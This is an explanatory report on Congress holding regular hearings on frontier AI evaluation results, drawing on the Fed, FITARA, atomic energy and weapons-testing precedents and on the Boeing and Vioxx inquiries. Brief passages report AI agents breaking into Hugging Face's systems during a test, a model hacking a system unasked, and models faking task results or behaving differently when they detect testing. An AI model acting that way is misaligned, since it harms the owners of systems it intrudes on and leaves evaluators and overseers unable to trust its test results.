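# Congressional hearings on frontier AI evaluation results

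## What a hearing can do and what a model evaluation shows

A congressional hearing is a formal session in which a committee of the US House of Representatives or the Senate questions witnesses and collects written evidence. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, evaluate them, as do a few government institutes and private organisations. Much of what people outside the companies know about the dangers of a particular model comes from these tests.

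Congress could hold regular hearings on frontier AI evaluation results, much as it hears from the chair of the Federal Reserve on monetary policy twice a year. How much it would gain depends on what a hearing can accomplish and how much an evaluation can prove, both of which are easy to overestimate.

### How a hearing works

Each chamber divides its work among committees by subject, such as banking, commerce or homeland security. Each committee's chair comes from the chamber's majority party, and the ranking member leads the minority party's side. The chair decides whether and when to hold a hearing, and on what topic. In the House, the chair must normally give a week's notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

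The minority's one guarantee is that its members on a House committee can call their own witnesses on at least one day if most of them ask before the hearing ends. The majority still controls the scheduling and logistics, according to a separate Congressional Research Service report on this rule (2025). So the chair decides whether to hold a hearing on evaluation results and how long to continue a series of them, unless a law or chamber rule requires otherwise.

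The chair opens the hearing by announcing its subject, and the ranking member usually makes an opening statement too. Witnesses then summarize their written testimony, which the committee posts at least 24 hours ahead where practicable. In the House, each committee member may then question each witness for five minutes, with the parties alternating, most often in order of seniority. A committee can allow selected members or staff longer turns, up to an hour, as long as both parties get equal time. It can take testimony with only two members present. Senate committees work in a similar way under separate rules. House committees adopt their own detailed rules at the start of each Congress, and the next Congress begins in January 2027.

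A hearing leaves a record made up of the transcript, the written testimony, any documents the committee accepts, and witnesses' answers to questions that members send later. *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a 2006 guide from the Congressional Research Service, treats building this record as one of the main uses of question time. For evaluation results, the record may be more useful than the hearing itself. If a developer tells a committee in March how it tested a model, and there is another hearing in September, a member can hold the company to its earlier answer.

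A House rule requires witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and contracts related to the subject of the hearing, similar payments from foreign governments, and any fiduciary post, such as a directorship, in an organisation with an interest in the matter. It does not cover fees from private companies. An evaluator whom a developer had paid to test its model would not have to disclose the payment under this rule, so a member would have to ask about it.

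The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings into four types. Confirmation hearings, which only the Senate holds, deal with the president's nominees and matter little here. A legislative hearing gathers information for a bill, which may not have been written yet. An oversight hearing reviews how the executive branch carries out public policy. An investigative hearing usually involves an allegation of wrongdoing by officials or by private people and companies. It tends to be more adversarial, and its witnesses are more likely to testify under oath and under subpoena, a legally binding demand for testimony or documents.

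These types overlap, and a hearing on AI testing can fit more than one. On the strict definition, a committee can hold an oversight hearing on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, but not on OpenAI or Anthropic, which are private companies. Ordinary political usage is looser. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a watchdog group urged Democrats that month to hold oversight hearings with the chief executives of technology companies. The choice of type still has practical effects. A company that comes in to explain its latest test results, as it did six months earlier, probably has less reason to let its lawyers write every answer than one summoned over alleged misconduct.

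### Accountability, and where the consequences come from

Members of Congress often say that they want to hold AI companies accountable, but the word can mean many things. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a label for anything good in government. He defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

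A committee makes a good forum by this standard. It can question a developer and pass judgement in a report or from the dais. It can also create the obligation, by subpoena if an invitation fails, although Bovens accepts informal obligations as well. Publishing results falls short of the definition. Developers release new models with a system card, a document that reports the model's evaluations and safeguards. Bovens would call that transparency, which gives a forum something to work with, but the company has not yet had to answer anyone's questions about the card.

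The weak point of a hearing is that the committee cannot fine a company or stop the release of a model. Either step requires a statute, which both chambers must pass and the president must ordinarily sign, and an agency or court to enforce it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes how far Congress was from such a statute on 29 September 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill that would set up an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. The request failed because a single objection blocks unanimous consent.

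A hearing on evaluation results may still hold a developer to account even if the committee imposes no sanction. Some scholars would count reporting, questioning and judgement as enough. Bovens disagrees, arguing that without the possibility of consequences the actor is merely providing information. But he requires only the possibility, and the forum need not impose the consequences itself. Audit offices in many countries, for example, expose waste that they have no power to correct, and leave it to parliament to press the minister. Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as having to give an account in front of television cameras. For an AI developer, the people who act on a bad hearing could be customers, investors, state regulators or a later Congress.

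There is some evidence that this kind of pressure works, but it concerns government agencies. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight has a significant and underrated effect on how federal agencies behave. Agencies depend on Congress for their money and powers, while AI developers do not, so this is better evidence of how a hearing could affect CAISI than of how it could affect OpenAI.

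### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) described two ways a committee can find out that there is something to ask about, and political scientists still use its names for them. In police-patrol oversight, members of Congress pick some of an agency's activities and inspect them for violations, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens, companies and interest groups watch the agency and complain about it, and members respond to the complaints.

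McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress were behaving rationally when they conducted few patrols, which critics had long taken as a sign of neglect. A patrol uses up hours on activities that turn out to be fine, and no voter thanks a legislator for those hours. With an alarm, the people who feel the harm do the watching at their own expense, and a legislator who helps them earns their gratitude. Congress may also learn of more problems through alarms, because a committee can inspect only a small sample while the people an agency affects are everywhere. The reward to legislators matters to this argument, and *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) likewise treats oversight as a way for them to claim credit and take positions as well as gather information.

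The argument assumes that outsiders can notice a problem. A farmer knows when a subsidy fails to arrive, but a dangerous ability in an AI model affects nobody until someone uses it, and before release hardly anyone outside the developer has touched the model. The company's own staff and the evaluators it lets in are best placed to raise an alarm early, but they may depend on the company for their salaries or access. Everyone else may learn of a problem from the damage it causes, as the AI-hosting company Hugging Face did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test.

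Problems may also be getting harder to recognise, even when they are in plain view. Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers. In an Associated Press report of December 2026, carried by WPXI, she said that more powerful models are harder to oversee because the reasons for their behaviour are harder to understand. She has a policy to promote, but if she is right, bystanders will raise fewer useful alarms as the models improve.

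Alarms also miss gradual change. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that the hacking abilities of the newest models had been building for nearly two years. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found and patched a flaw in a widely used database. By late spring 2025, a Berkeley team using the leading models had found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and later that summer Google reported that its own agent had found roughly 20. Meserole concluded that the abilities of 2026 should have surprised no one and that policymakers had paid too little attention to the trend.

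Those counts come from different teams using different tools on different software, so they show a rough trend at best. Meserole, who concluded from the trend that government should strengthen existing voluntary channels before it builds new ones, also runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large AI companies support. Still, probably no one would have complained to Congress about any one of those results, and a committee that looked at the evidence every six months could have seen all of them.

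Patrols still take a lot of time, and the old objection that much of it is wasted is stronger when few members can judge a technical result without help. Congress can use patrols and alarms together, as the Warner bill proposed. Its patrol was a requirement that developers give the new board access to a model at least 45 days before release. Its alarm was a requirement that they report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. A regular hearing would be a patrol in which evaluators do most of the checking.

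### What the tests measure, and who runs them

The evaluators look for different things. A capability test measures whether a model can do a task at all. CyBench, for example, is a set of cybersecurity tasks that require an AI agent to find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. According to Meserole, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every one. A success like that is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because testers might have got a different result if they had worked harder to bring out the model's full ability (the field calls this elicitation). Once a model completes every task, the test can't measure how much further the model's ability goes.

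A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might give it a programming task that it cannot finish honestly and count how often it fakes the result. The count covers only behaviour under test conditions, and a model that can tell it is being tested may act differently elsewhere.

In a safeguard test, people try to get past the protections around a model. Chemists might spend several days prompting it for instructions for making a nerve agent, which it should refuse to give. If they fail, the developer has learned that those chemists did not get through in the time they had, which is useful but does not prove that nobody will.

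The differences between these tests matter in a hearing because a developer can answer a question truthfully with results from the wrong test. A model can be very good at hacking, refuse nearly every request to hack, and still break into a system unasked while doing another task. A witness who says that the model "did well in safety testing" could mean only that it refused requests to hack.

Developers run most of these tests on their own models. They have the best access to the system and the most technical knowledge of it, but also an obvious interest in how the results look. CAISI works with them through arrangements that Meserole describes as bilateral and voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also runs its own tests. Meserole cites a complex "cyber range" it built, a simulated network for testing attacks, which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved in spring 2026.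 Independent evaluators outside government, such as the US non-profit METR, generally need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

A committee's power to get evidence about an evaluation depends on who ran it. The committee can summon CAISI's officials as part of ordinary oversight, and it can subpoena an American developer or non-profit. Some of the most useful public evidence on American models comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Because the institute is part of a foreign government, a committee can invite its staff to testify but has no practical way to compel them.

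As of December 2026, hearings on AI mostly follow events. Early that month, a technology executive faced lawmakers in one private and one public hearing over a security concern arising from his personal life. The House subcommittee hearing on 4 June at which Meserole testified came closer to the subject of evaluation, but it was about infrastructure security, and one witness used test results as illustrations. In November, a cross-party group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal body without a committee's powers. It is to assess the causes when AI systems malfunction and advise Congress on its response, so it will also act after the fact. Democrats take over both chambers in January and have promised more oversight of AI companies. Neither Lau and colleagues nor the Associated Press report mentions a regularly scheduled hearing on evaluation results, and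 Congress does not appear to have one.

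## Regular hearings in other technical fields

Four arrangements for regular congressional scrutiny of other technical fields are useful precedents. The chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, testifies twice a year on monetary policy. A House committee spent years grading federal agencies on how they manage their computing. A joint committee of both chambers oversaw atomic energy from 1946 to 1977, and a testing office inside the Pentagon reports to Congress each year on whether new weapons work. All were based in statute except the computing grades, which depended on the goodwill of whoever chaired the subcommittee.

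### The Federal Reserve chair's testimony

The monetary policy hearings began with members of the House who wanted the Fed to answer to Congress. Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House banking committee, had spent years campaigning for this. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Origins of the Modern Era of the Federal Reserve*, his successor Henry Reuss used the reforming mood after the 1974 election to advance a resolution that required the Fed chair to appear before the banking committees every quarter. Congress then made its review of monetary policy permanent law in the *Federal Reserve Reform Act of 1977*.

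The Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, usually called Humphrey-Hawkins after its sponsors, added a timetable. The bill text that the Federal Reserve circulated to its regional bank presidents required the Fed's board to send Congress independent written reports by 20 February and 20 July each year. Federal Reserve History's *Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 (Humphrey-Hawkins)* describes an earlier, stronger proposal by Senator Hubert Humphrey, under which the president would have recommended a monetary policy and the Fed would have had fifteen days to explain any departure from it. That proposal failed, and the Fed kept its freedom to set policy in exchange for explaining itself to Congress.

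Congress later nearly ended the reporting duty by accident. A 1995 law ended a long list of reports that agencies owed to Congress, including the Fed's. In *End of Humphrey-Hawkins Reporting Requirement* (1999), Alan Greenspan, then the chair, told colleagues that only one person at the Fed had noticed. The House took up a bill to save the report, the *Banking and Housing Agency Accountability Preservation Act*, and Congress wrote the present duty into law in December 2000 (U.S. Code, *Appearances before and reports to the Congress*, 2000). The hearings that people still call Humphrey-Hawkins now rest on that later statute. Anyone drafting a similar duty for AI should check that no general clean-up of reporting requirements can remove it.

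The present law, the Federal Reserve Act's *Section 2B. Appearances Before and Reports to the Congress*, sets who testifies, to which committees and when. In even-numbered years, the Federal Reserve chair testifies to the House committee around 20 February and the Senate committee around 20 July. In odd-numbered years, the order reverses. The other committee can request its own hearing afterwards, and in practice both committees hold one each time, so the chair testifies four times a year.

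The Fed's board must submit a written report with each hearing. The statute lists what the report must take into account, including employment, production, investment, productivity, exchange rates and prices, so the Fed can't quietly leave out unemployment in a bad year. The Fed is reporting on its own performance, but members of Congress can check much of the report against the job and price figures that other federal agencies publish.

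A duty to testify that is assigned to one office also fails when that office is vacant. Congress created a second pair of yearly hearings, on bank supervision, and assigned them to the Fed's Vice Chairman for Supervision. While that post was vacant, members wanted the chair, Janet Yellen, to testify instead. The House Financial Services Committee later considered the *Federal Reserve Supervision Testimony Clarification Act*, which would have required the chair, or someone the chair designated, to testify during a vacancy.

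### What researchers found in the transcripts

These hearings have covered one subject for decades, so researchers can study whether lawmakers and witnesses respond to each other. Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, has done the most detailed work. For her book *Deliberating American monetary policy* (2013), she used software to analyze transcripts of congressional hearings and the Fed's policy meetings from 1976 to 2008. She also interviewed participants.

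Schonhardt-Bailey (2013) found in *Congress has a very limited ability to hold central bankers to account* that successive Fed chairs mostly discussed the technicalities of monetary policy, while members of Congress talked about other things, such as energy, education and government spending. Members engaged with only one core topic, jobs, and mainly Democrats raised it.

She blamed features of Congress itself more than party conflict. Members won no votes by understanding inflation, and most lacked the expertise. Alice Rivlin, a former vice chair of the Fed, said that members found monetary policy mysterious and avoided it because they did not want to sound stupid. The cameras tempted members to perform. The House committee, with more than 70 members, was so large that many did not get to ask a question and stayed away. Several of her most critical interviewees came from the Fed, which has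 its own reasons to think poorly of its overseers. But Evan Bayh, a former senator, also said that members had too many complex issues and too little time or staff to go into detail.

All of this would probably apply to AI evaluations, and the expertise problem could be worse. Members have heard of inflation and have constituents who complain about it, but few voters will ask their representative how testers drew out a model's full hacking ability.

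*The accountability gap* (Schonhardt-Bailey, Dann and Chapman, 2022) compares Congress with the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which questions the Bank of England about its regular inflation reports. The study covers twelve congressional hearings and ten British ones from 2006 to 2009, when both countries went through the same financial crisis.

Their software grouped words that tend to occur together into themes, such as inflation or bank lending, and then measured which speakers used the language of each theme. The researchers took it as a sign of real dialogue when both central bankers and legislators used a theme's language. They found this on every theme in the British hearings. In Congress, Ben Bernanke, the Fed chair, used very different language from the members. The clearest overlap in the House was between Bernanke and one Republican on the regulation of consumer lending,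 which is not monetary policy.

Central bankers did 72% of the talking in Britain's Treasury Committee, while the Fed chair did 43% in the House and 47% in the Senate. Thanks, procedure and other pleasantries made up 25% of the text that the software could classify in the House and 31% in the Senate. The British hearings had no such theme.

The researchers also read a random sample of 119 exchanges, each a single legislator's turn with the head of the central bank. They scored each exchange from 0 to 4 on partisanship, use of stories, quality of response, and "accountability". They defined accountability as how far the questions concerned monetary policy and whether the legislator followed up. The British committee averaged 3.5 or more for accountability every year. The two congressional committees scored between 1.75 and 2.83 in 2006 and 2007, and came close to the British level in 2008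 and 2009, as the crisis hit.

At a House hearing in July 2006, Representative Gwen Moore talked at length about wages, corporate profits and unemployment among Black men in Milwaukee before asking Bernanke her question. In June 2008, the British MP Jim Cousins raised a similar concern in one sentence with the governor, Mervyn King, and asked what King could do to restrain bankers' pay. After King replied, Cousins quoted what King had told the committee about pay on 29 April and asked whether he would follow through, a kind of follow-up that regular hearings make possible.

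The scores deserve some caution. The samples were small, with only four Senate exchanges for 2006. The two coders at first disagreed more often about the House exchanges than about the British ones, and the scale gives higher scores to a style of questioning that is more common in the Treasury Committee. Part of the gap may also come from the format. The Bank of England sends several members of its rate-setting committee, who specialise in different topics and sometimes disagree in front of the MPs, while the Fed chair appears alone.

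The two legislatures also differ in other ways whose effects the study could not separate. The Treasury Committee had 11 to 13 members, discouraged prepared statements, monitored attendance more closely, and did not write legislation. It had about eight staff, while the House committee had 75 and the Senate committee 55, so staff numbers alone do not explain good questions. Schonhardt-Bailey and colleagues suspected that reading out statements directly harms dialogue, but did not test this.

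The data fit two interpretations of the improvement in Congress during the crisis. Members may take a technical hearing seriously only when something has gone wrong, in which case holding one every six months would produce many weak hearings. Or the hearings in quiet years may be worth the trouble, because in 2008 Congress already had a witness, a report and a scheduled date.

Akbik (2025), in *Is the grass really greener on the other side?*, compared the Fed's hearings with those of the European Central Bank before the European Parliament. She classified 1,014 questions from March 2020 to March 2022, when both banks were responding to the pandemic, and ranked them by how much they demanded of the witness. From least to most demanding, the categories were requests for an opinion, for information, for justification, for a change of policy and for someone to be punished.

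Members of Congress asked 3.4 times as many questions as members of the European Parliament. A two-hour Senate hearing contained 96 questions on average, compared with 29 in a European session of the same length. But members of Congress mostly asked only for information. Akbik classed 89% of the Fed chair's answers as transparency, meaning that he supplied facts or views, and 7% as explanations or defences of the Fed's actions. For the European Central Bank, the figures were 44% and 41%.

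In one Senate exchange, Elizabeth Warren asked the Fed chair, Jerome Powell, whether jobs were coming back at the same rate for Black and white Americans, and then corrected him on the figures. The exchange was engaging to watch and put a fact on the record, but Warren did not ask Powell to justify a decision.

Akbik suggests that Congress may press less hard because it can rewrite the Fed's mandate, while the European Parliament cannot rewrite the European Central Bank's. She also left out extra hearings on the Fed's emergency lending, where some of the tougher questions may have come up. Still, her result suggests that judging an AI hearing by the number of questions members ask can be misleading, because a developer could answer a hundred short questions about test scores without having to explain why it released the model.

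These studies measure the quality of the discussion, which can improve without improving monetary policy. They also reveal a gap in the procedure. Members do not have to reach a view on what they have heard, because neither the congressional committees nor the British one votes or writes a report after these hearings.

### The FITARA scorecards

The computing scorecards dealt with the expertise problem by giving members a letter grade for each agency. In December 2014, Congress passed the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), which gave agencies' chief information officers more control over computing budgets and pushed agencies to close surplus data centres. The law did not require a scorecard or a hearing. The House Oversight Committee created the scorecard itself and published the first one in November 2015.

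The scorecard grades the 24 largest federal agencies and normally comes out twice a year. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, helps to compile the grades. At first these covered four areas: closing data centres, cutting duplicate spending, delivering software in small steps, and being open about which projects were at risk. At the hearings, members could ask the responsible official why an agency's grade was so low, without needing to understand data centres themselves.

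On the first scorecard, two agencies got a B, five a C, fourteen a D and three an F. By August 2020, no agency had a D or an F. Agencies also reported billions of dollars in savings over these years. These results are the best evidence that the scorecards worked, but they only suggest it. Agencies supplied much of the underlying data themselves, so some of the improvement may reflect better reporting. Some of the savings would probably have come anyway, since agencies were closing data centres before the law passed.

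Jonathan Feibus, the chief information security officer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said the scorecard helped his agency assess how well its computing met the needs of its mission, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies contend with new metrics, another missing hearing for IT acquisition reform* (2024). Because the scorecard grades his agency, he had reason to be polite about it.

The committee kept changing what it measured. It added software licences, cybersecurity and modernisation funds, and in 2022 it retired the data-centre measure, on which almost all agencies now scored well. Some overall grades fell as a result, although those agencies had not become worse at managing computers. Changing the measures prevents the committee from comparing one year with another, but if it keeps them, every agency gets an A and the grades no longer distinguish between agencies. AI evaluators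 face the same choice much sooner, because models can master a new test within months.

The hearings proved less durable than the grades. The scorecard's main advocate was Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat. When Republicans took the House in 2023, he became the subcommittee's ranking member and Nancy Mace became its chair. Connolly issued the sixteenth and seventeenth scorecards on his own, without a hearing. For the seventeenth, in February 2024, he held a roundtable with agency officials instead. He told Nextgov/FCW that Republicans had promised a year earlier to return to twice-yearly bipartisan hearings and had then "strung us along".

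A ranking member can publish a scorecard but can't make agencies send witnesses to an official hearing. Connolly, who had kept the scorecard going when the majority lost interest, died in May 2025. If regular hearings on AI evaluations exist only because one chair likes them, they will probably end around the time that chair leaves.

Since 2024 a House subcommittee has also used a scorecard to track the Pentagon's attempts to pass a financial audit, which it has never done in full, according to Defense News' *DoD faces mounting pressure to pass clean audit for the first time*. At one hearing Representative Kweisi Mfume said he could not vote for a large increase in the defence budget because of those failures. Members would not be able to withhold budget increases from most AI developers.

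### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, in the same law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear programme from the army. The committee had nine members from each chamber. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to the floor of both chambers, so it both wrote nuclear law and oversaw how it was carried out. It is the nearest precedent for recent proposals to give AI a joint or select committee of its own.

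The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so the committee did not have to know what to ask for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then opened nuclear power to private companies and required the committee to hold hearings early in each session of Congress on the development, growth and state of the atomic energy industry. Commission officials, reactor makers and electricity companies testified. The committee could meet in public or in private, and much of its other business was secret.

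These hearings resemble an AI hearing more than the Fed's do, because private companies were building something powerful and poorly understood, and the government held much of the technical knowledge. Members served for many years, had a specialist staff, and came to know the subject well. In 1957 the committee also held long public hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, which made scientists' disagreements about the health risks public at a time when the commission preferred to reassure people.

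A 1956 case exposed a weakness in the duty to inform. A group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's safety advisers wrote that there was not yet enough information to be confident that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commission granted a construction permit anyway and did not publish the advisers' letter. It offered to show the letter to the joint committee only if the committee kept it confidential.

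Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee, was furious. The requirement to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" had let the commission decide how to share the most important evaluation it had. In 1957 Congress established the safety advisers in statute and required the commission to publish their reports on reactor applications automatically. The reactor went into operation and suffered a partial meltdown in 1966. AI developers also receive unwelcome reports from outside testers, and a committee could face the same problem if developers decide how to share them.

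The joint committee's main weakness was that it wanted nuclear power to succeed. In 1956 two of its members, Senator Albert Gore Sr. and Representative Chet Holifield, sponsored a bill for the government to build power reactors itself because they thought private industry was moving too slowly. The committee also pushed through a cap on how much the industry would have to pay after an accident. By the 1970s critics charged that the committee promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee.

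The same charge had already led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, so that one agency would regulate nuclear power and another would develop it. In 1977 Congress abolished the committee and divided its work among other committees. Specialising had made its members knowledgeable, and it may also have made them loyal to the industry, since a committee that oversees only one industry becomes more important as that industry grows. An AI committee whose members see themselves as defenders of American leadership in AI would face a similar temptation to favour the industry.

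### The Pentagon's weapons tester

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is independent but isn't guaranteed a hearing in Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 because members thought the armed services were too lenient when testing their own weapons. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. The services still run most of these tests, but the director approves the test plans, has access to the data, and judges separately whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works.

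The law protects this judgement in several ways. The Senate has to confirm the director. The director sends an annual report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress at the same time, so the secretary can add comments but cannot edit it first. The law keeps the manufacturer's staff out of most operational testing. A major weapon cannot normally go into full production until the director has reported on its tests to the congressional defence committees.

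In an early case, the Secretary of Defense cancelled the Army's Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun with computer-guided aim, after realistic operational tests showed that it added little to the weapons the Army already had. The government had spent about $1.8 billion on it by 1985. Such cancellations are rare, and more often the director's reports list a weapon's faults year after year while the Pentagon keeps buying it.

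No law requires a committee to hold a hearing on the annual report. Some members use it when they question military officials about the budget, but they are free to ignore it. Since the report published in January 2022, the office has put some of its findings in a restricted edition that the public cannot read.

The office is also vulnerable to staff cuts, despite its legal protections. The law says that the director must have sufficient staff but gives no number. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, less than half its previous size. He said that a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its right to report to Congress but lost many of the staff who would have worked on its reports.

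That is a concern for any plan to build AI hearings around CAISI, which has less protection than the weapons tester because it tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot delay a release. A regular hearing might help a little, since a committee that expects a report every year is more likely to notice when the report contains less.

### Which features carry over to AI

A committee can copy the Fed's hearing schedule much more easily than the agreement about what the Fed is for. The Fed is the most appealing model, but it is the least similar to frontier AI in that respect. It is a single public body whose goals Congress set in law, and economists broadly agree on how to measure prices and employment. Frontier AI comes from several competing private companies. Congress has not set goals for them, and evaluators have no settled measures of how dangerous a model is.

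| Feature | Precedent | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing dates in statute | Federal Reserve | Yes. But models come out at irregular times, so one could be in public use for months before the next hearing. |
| Written report with required contents | Federal Reserve | Partly. Congress could require the same headings from every developer, but the results under them may come from different tests. |
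| One witness who answers for the whole field | Federal Reserve | No. Several developers would have to testify, along with the bodies that test their models. |
| Public figures to check the witness against | Federal Reserve | Mostly no. Developers control much of the evidence, and outside testers usually need their cooperation. |
| Letter grades that a non-expert can use | FITARA | With care. Models quickly outgrow tests, and a grade could suggest more certainty than the test supports. |
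| Analysis from GAO | FITARA | Partly. GAO could examine CAISI, but its rights of access mainly cover federal agencies, not private developers. |
| Duty to keep a committee informed without being asked | Atomic energy | Only with a new law. The original duty bound a government commission, and companies would object that it exposed trade secrets. |
| A specialist committee | Atomic energy | Yes, with the same risk that it becomes an advocate for the industry. |
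| Independent tester that reports directly to Congress | Weapons testing | Partly. CAISI could report to Congress, but it lacks the weapons tester's legal independence and guaranteed access. |
| Tests that must come before full production | Weapons testing | Not at present. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a weapon, but developers sell AI models to everyone. |

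## Hearings after technical failures

Most regular hearings would take place when nothing has gone wrong. But the best-documented cases of Congress examining a company's technical tests followed deaths in Boeing 737 MAX crashes, among users of the painkiller Vioxx, and in Toyota cars that sped up without warning. In each case, the company held engineering records or test results that outsiders had not seen, as AI developers do now. The Boeing and Vioxx investigations contributed to laws that made companies disclose more. The Toyota hearings publicized a technical claim before any neutral party had tested it.

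### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 more. Each time, a faulty sensor sent false readings to flight-control software called MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. Within days of the second crash, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee began investigating Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane as safe.

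The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. According to its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee held five hearings, sent 23 letters and conducted two dozen official interviews. It collected about 600,000 pages of records, nearly 550,000 of them from Boeing. The FAA was slow to supply about 42,000 pages, and the Department of Transportation, which oversees it, would not say how many more were still to come.

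By the first hearing in May 2019, journalists and Boeing had already made much public, including that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual. The committee added evidence of what Boeing and the FAA had known, and when.

Its most important discovery was that a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator in 2012 took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. One simulator session is weak evidence of how most pilots would react, but Boeing's engineers thought the result important enough to include in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing found no record of sharing those documents with the FAA, and no rule required it to share them. At least four Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised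 to check the plane on its behalf knew of the result and did not report it.

Other documents suggested why Boeing had played down MCAS. According to minutes from 2013, presenting it as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. FAA records showed that after the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

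Committee staff also questioned officials in private. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved a 2016 redesign that made MCAS more powerful. He told staff that he had not known then that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken so long to respond to it in a simulator. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, had not heard of the simulator test when staff interviewed him, although a widely reported hearing had made it public five weeks earlier.

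The final report's summary lists about 70 findings. Judging by the footnotes, only two or three rest mainly on hearing testimony, about eight on staff interviews, and most of the others on emails, presentations, letters and other written material. One of the findings from a hearing rests on the testimony of Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor. He said he had told a manager that the military would stop production over safety problems like those he was seeing, and that the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

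This count probably understates what the hearings contributed, because a company that expects a hearing has more reason to hand over its records. The hearings also let members confront Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, with the documents in public, and led to written questions afterwards. In one answer, the FAA admitted that it had drafted a reference to MCAS for its emergency notice after the first crash and then deleted it. Boeing answered that it had relied on industry-wide assumptions about how pilots would react, which the committee could compare with the simulator result.

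Democratic staff wrote the final report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the committee's Democratic and Republican leaders sponsored a bill together, and in December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending package. The act requires makers of large passenger planes to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. It also gives the FAA more control over the company employees who do checks on its behalf and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

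The link between evidence and law is unusually clear here because the committee had argued that the undisclosed simulator test showed the need for a disclosure rule. Crash investigators and an international panel of aviation regulators also influenced the law by criticising how Boeing and the FAA shared information.

The law dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Pierson had warned the committee about quality problems at the same factory four years earlier.

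### Vioxx

Merck withdrew its arthritis painkiller Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial found that the drug about doubled patients' risk of a heart attack or stroke compared with a placebo. Seven weeks later, the Senate Finance Committee held a one-day hearing on how Merck and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had handled the drug.

The heart attack risk from Vioxx was already public before the hearing. An earlier Merck trial called VIGOR had found five times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. The FDA received those results in June 2000, and a leading medical journal published them that November. The hearing added an account of the arguments inside the agency and the company, as the transcript in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005) shows.

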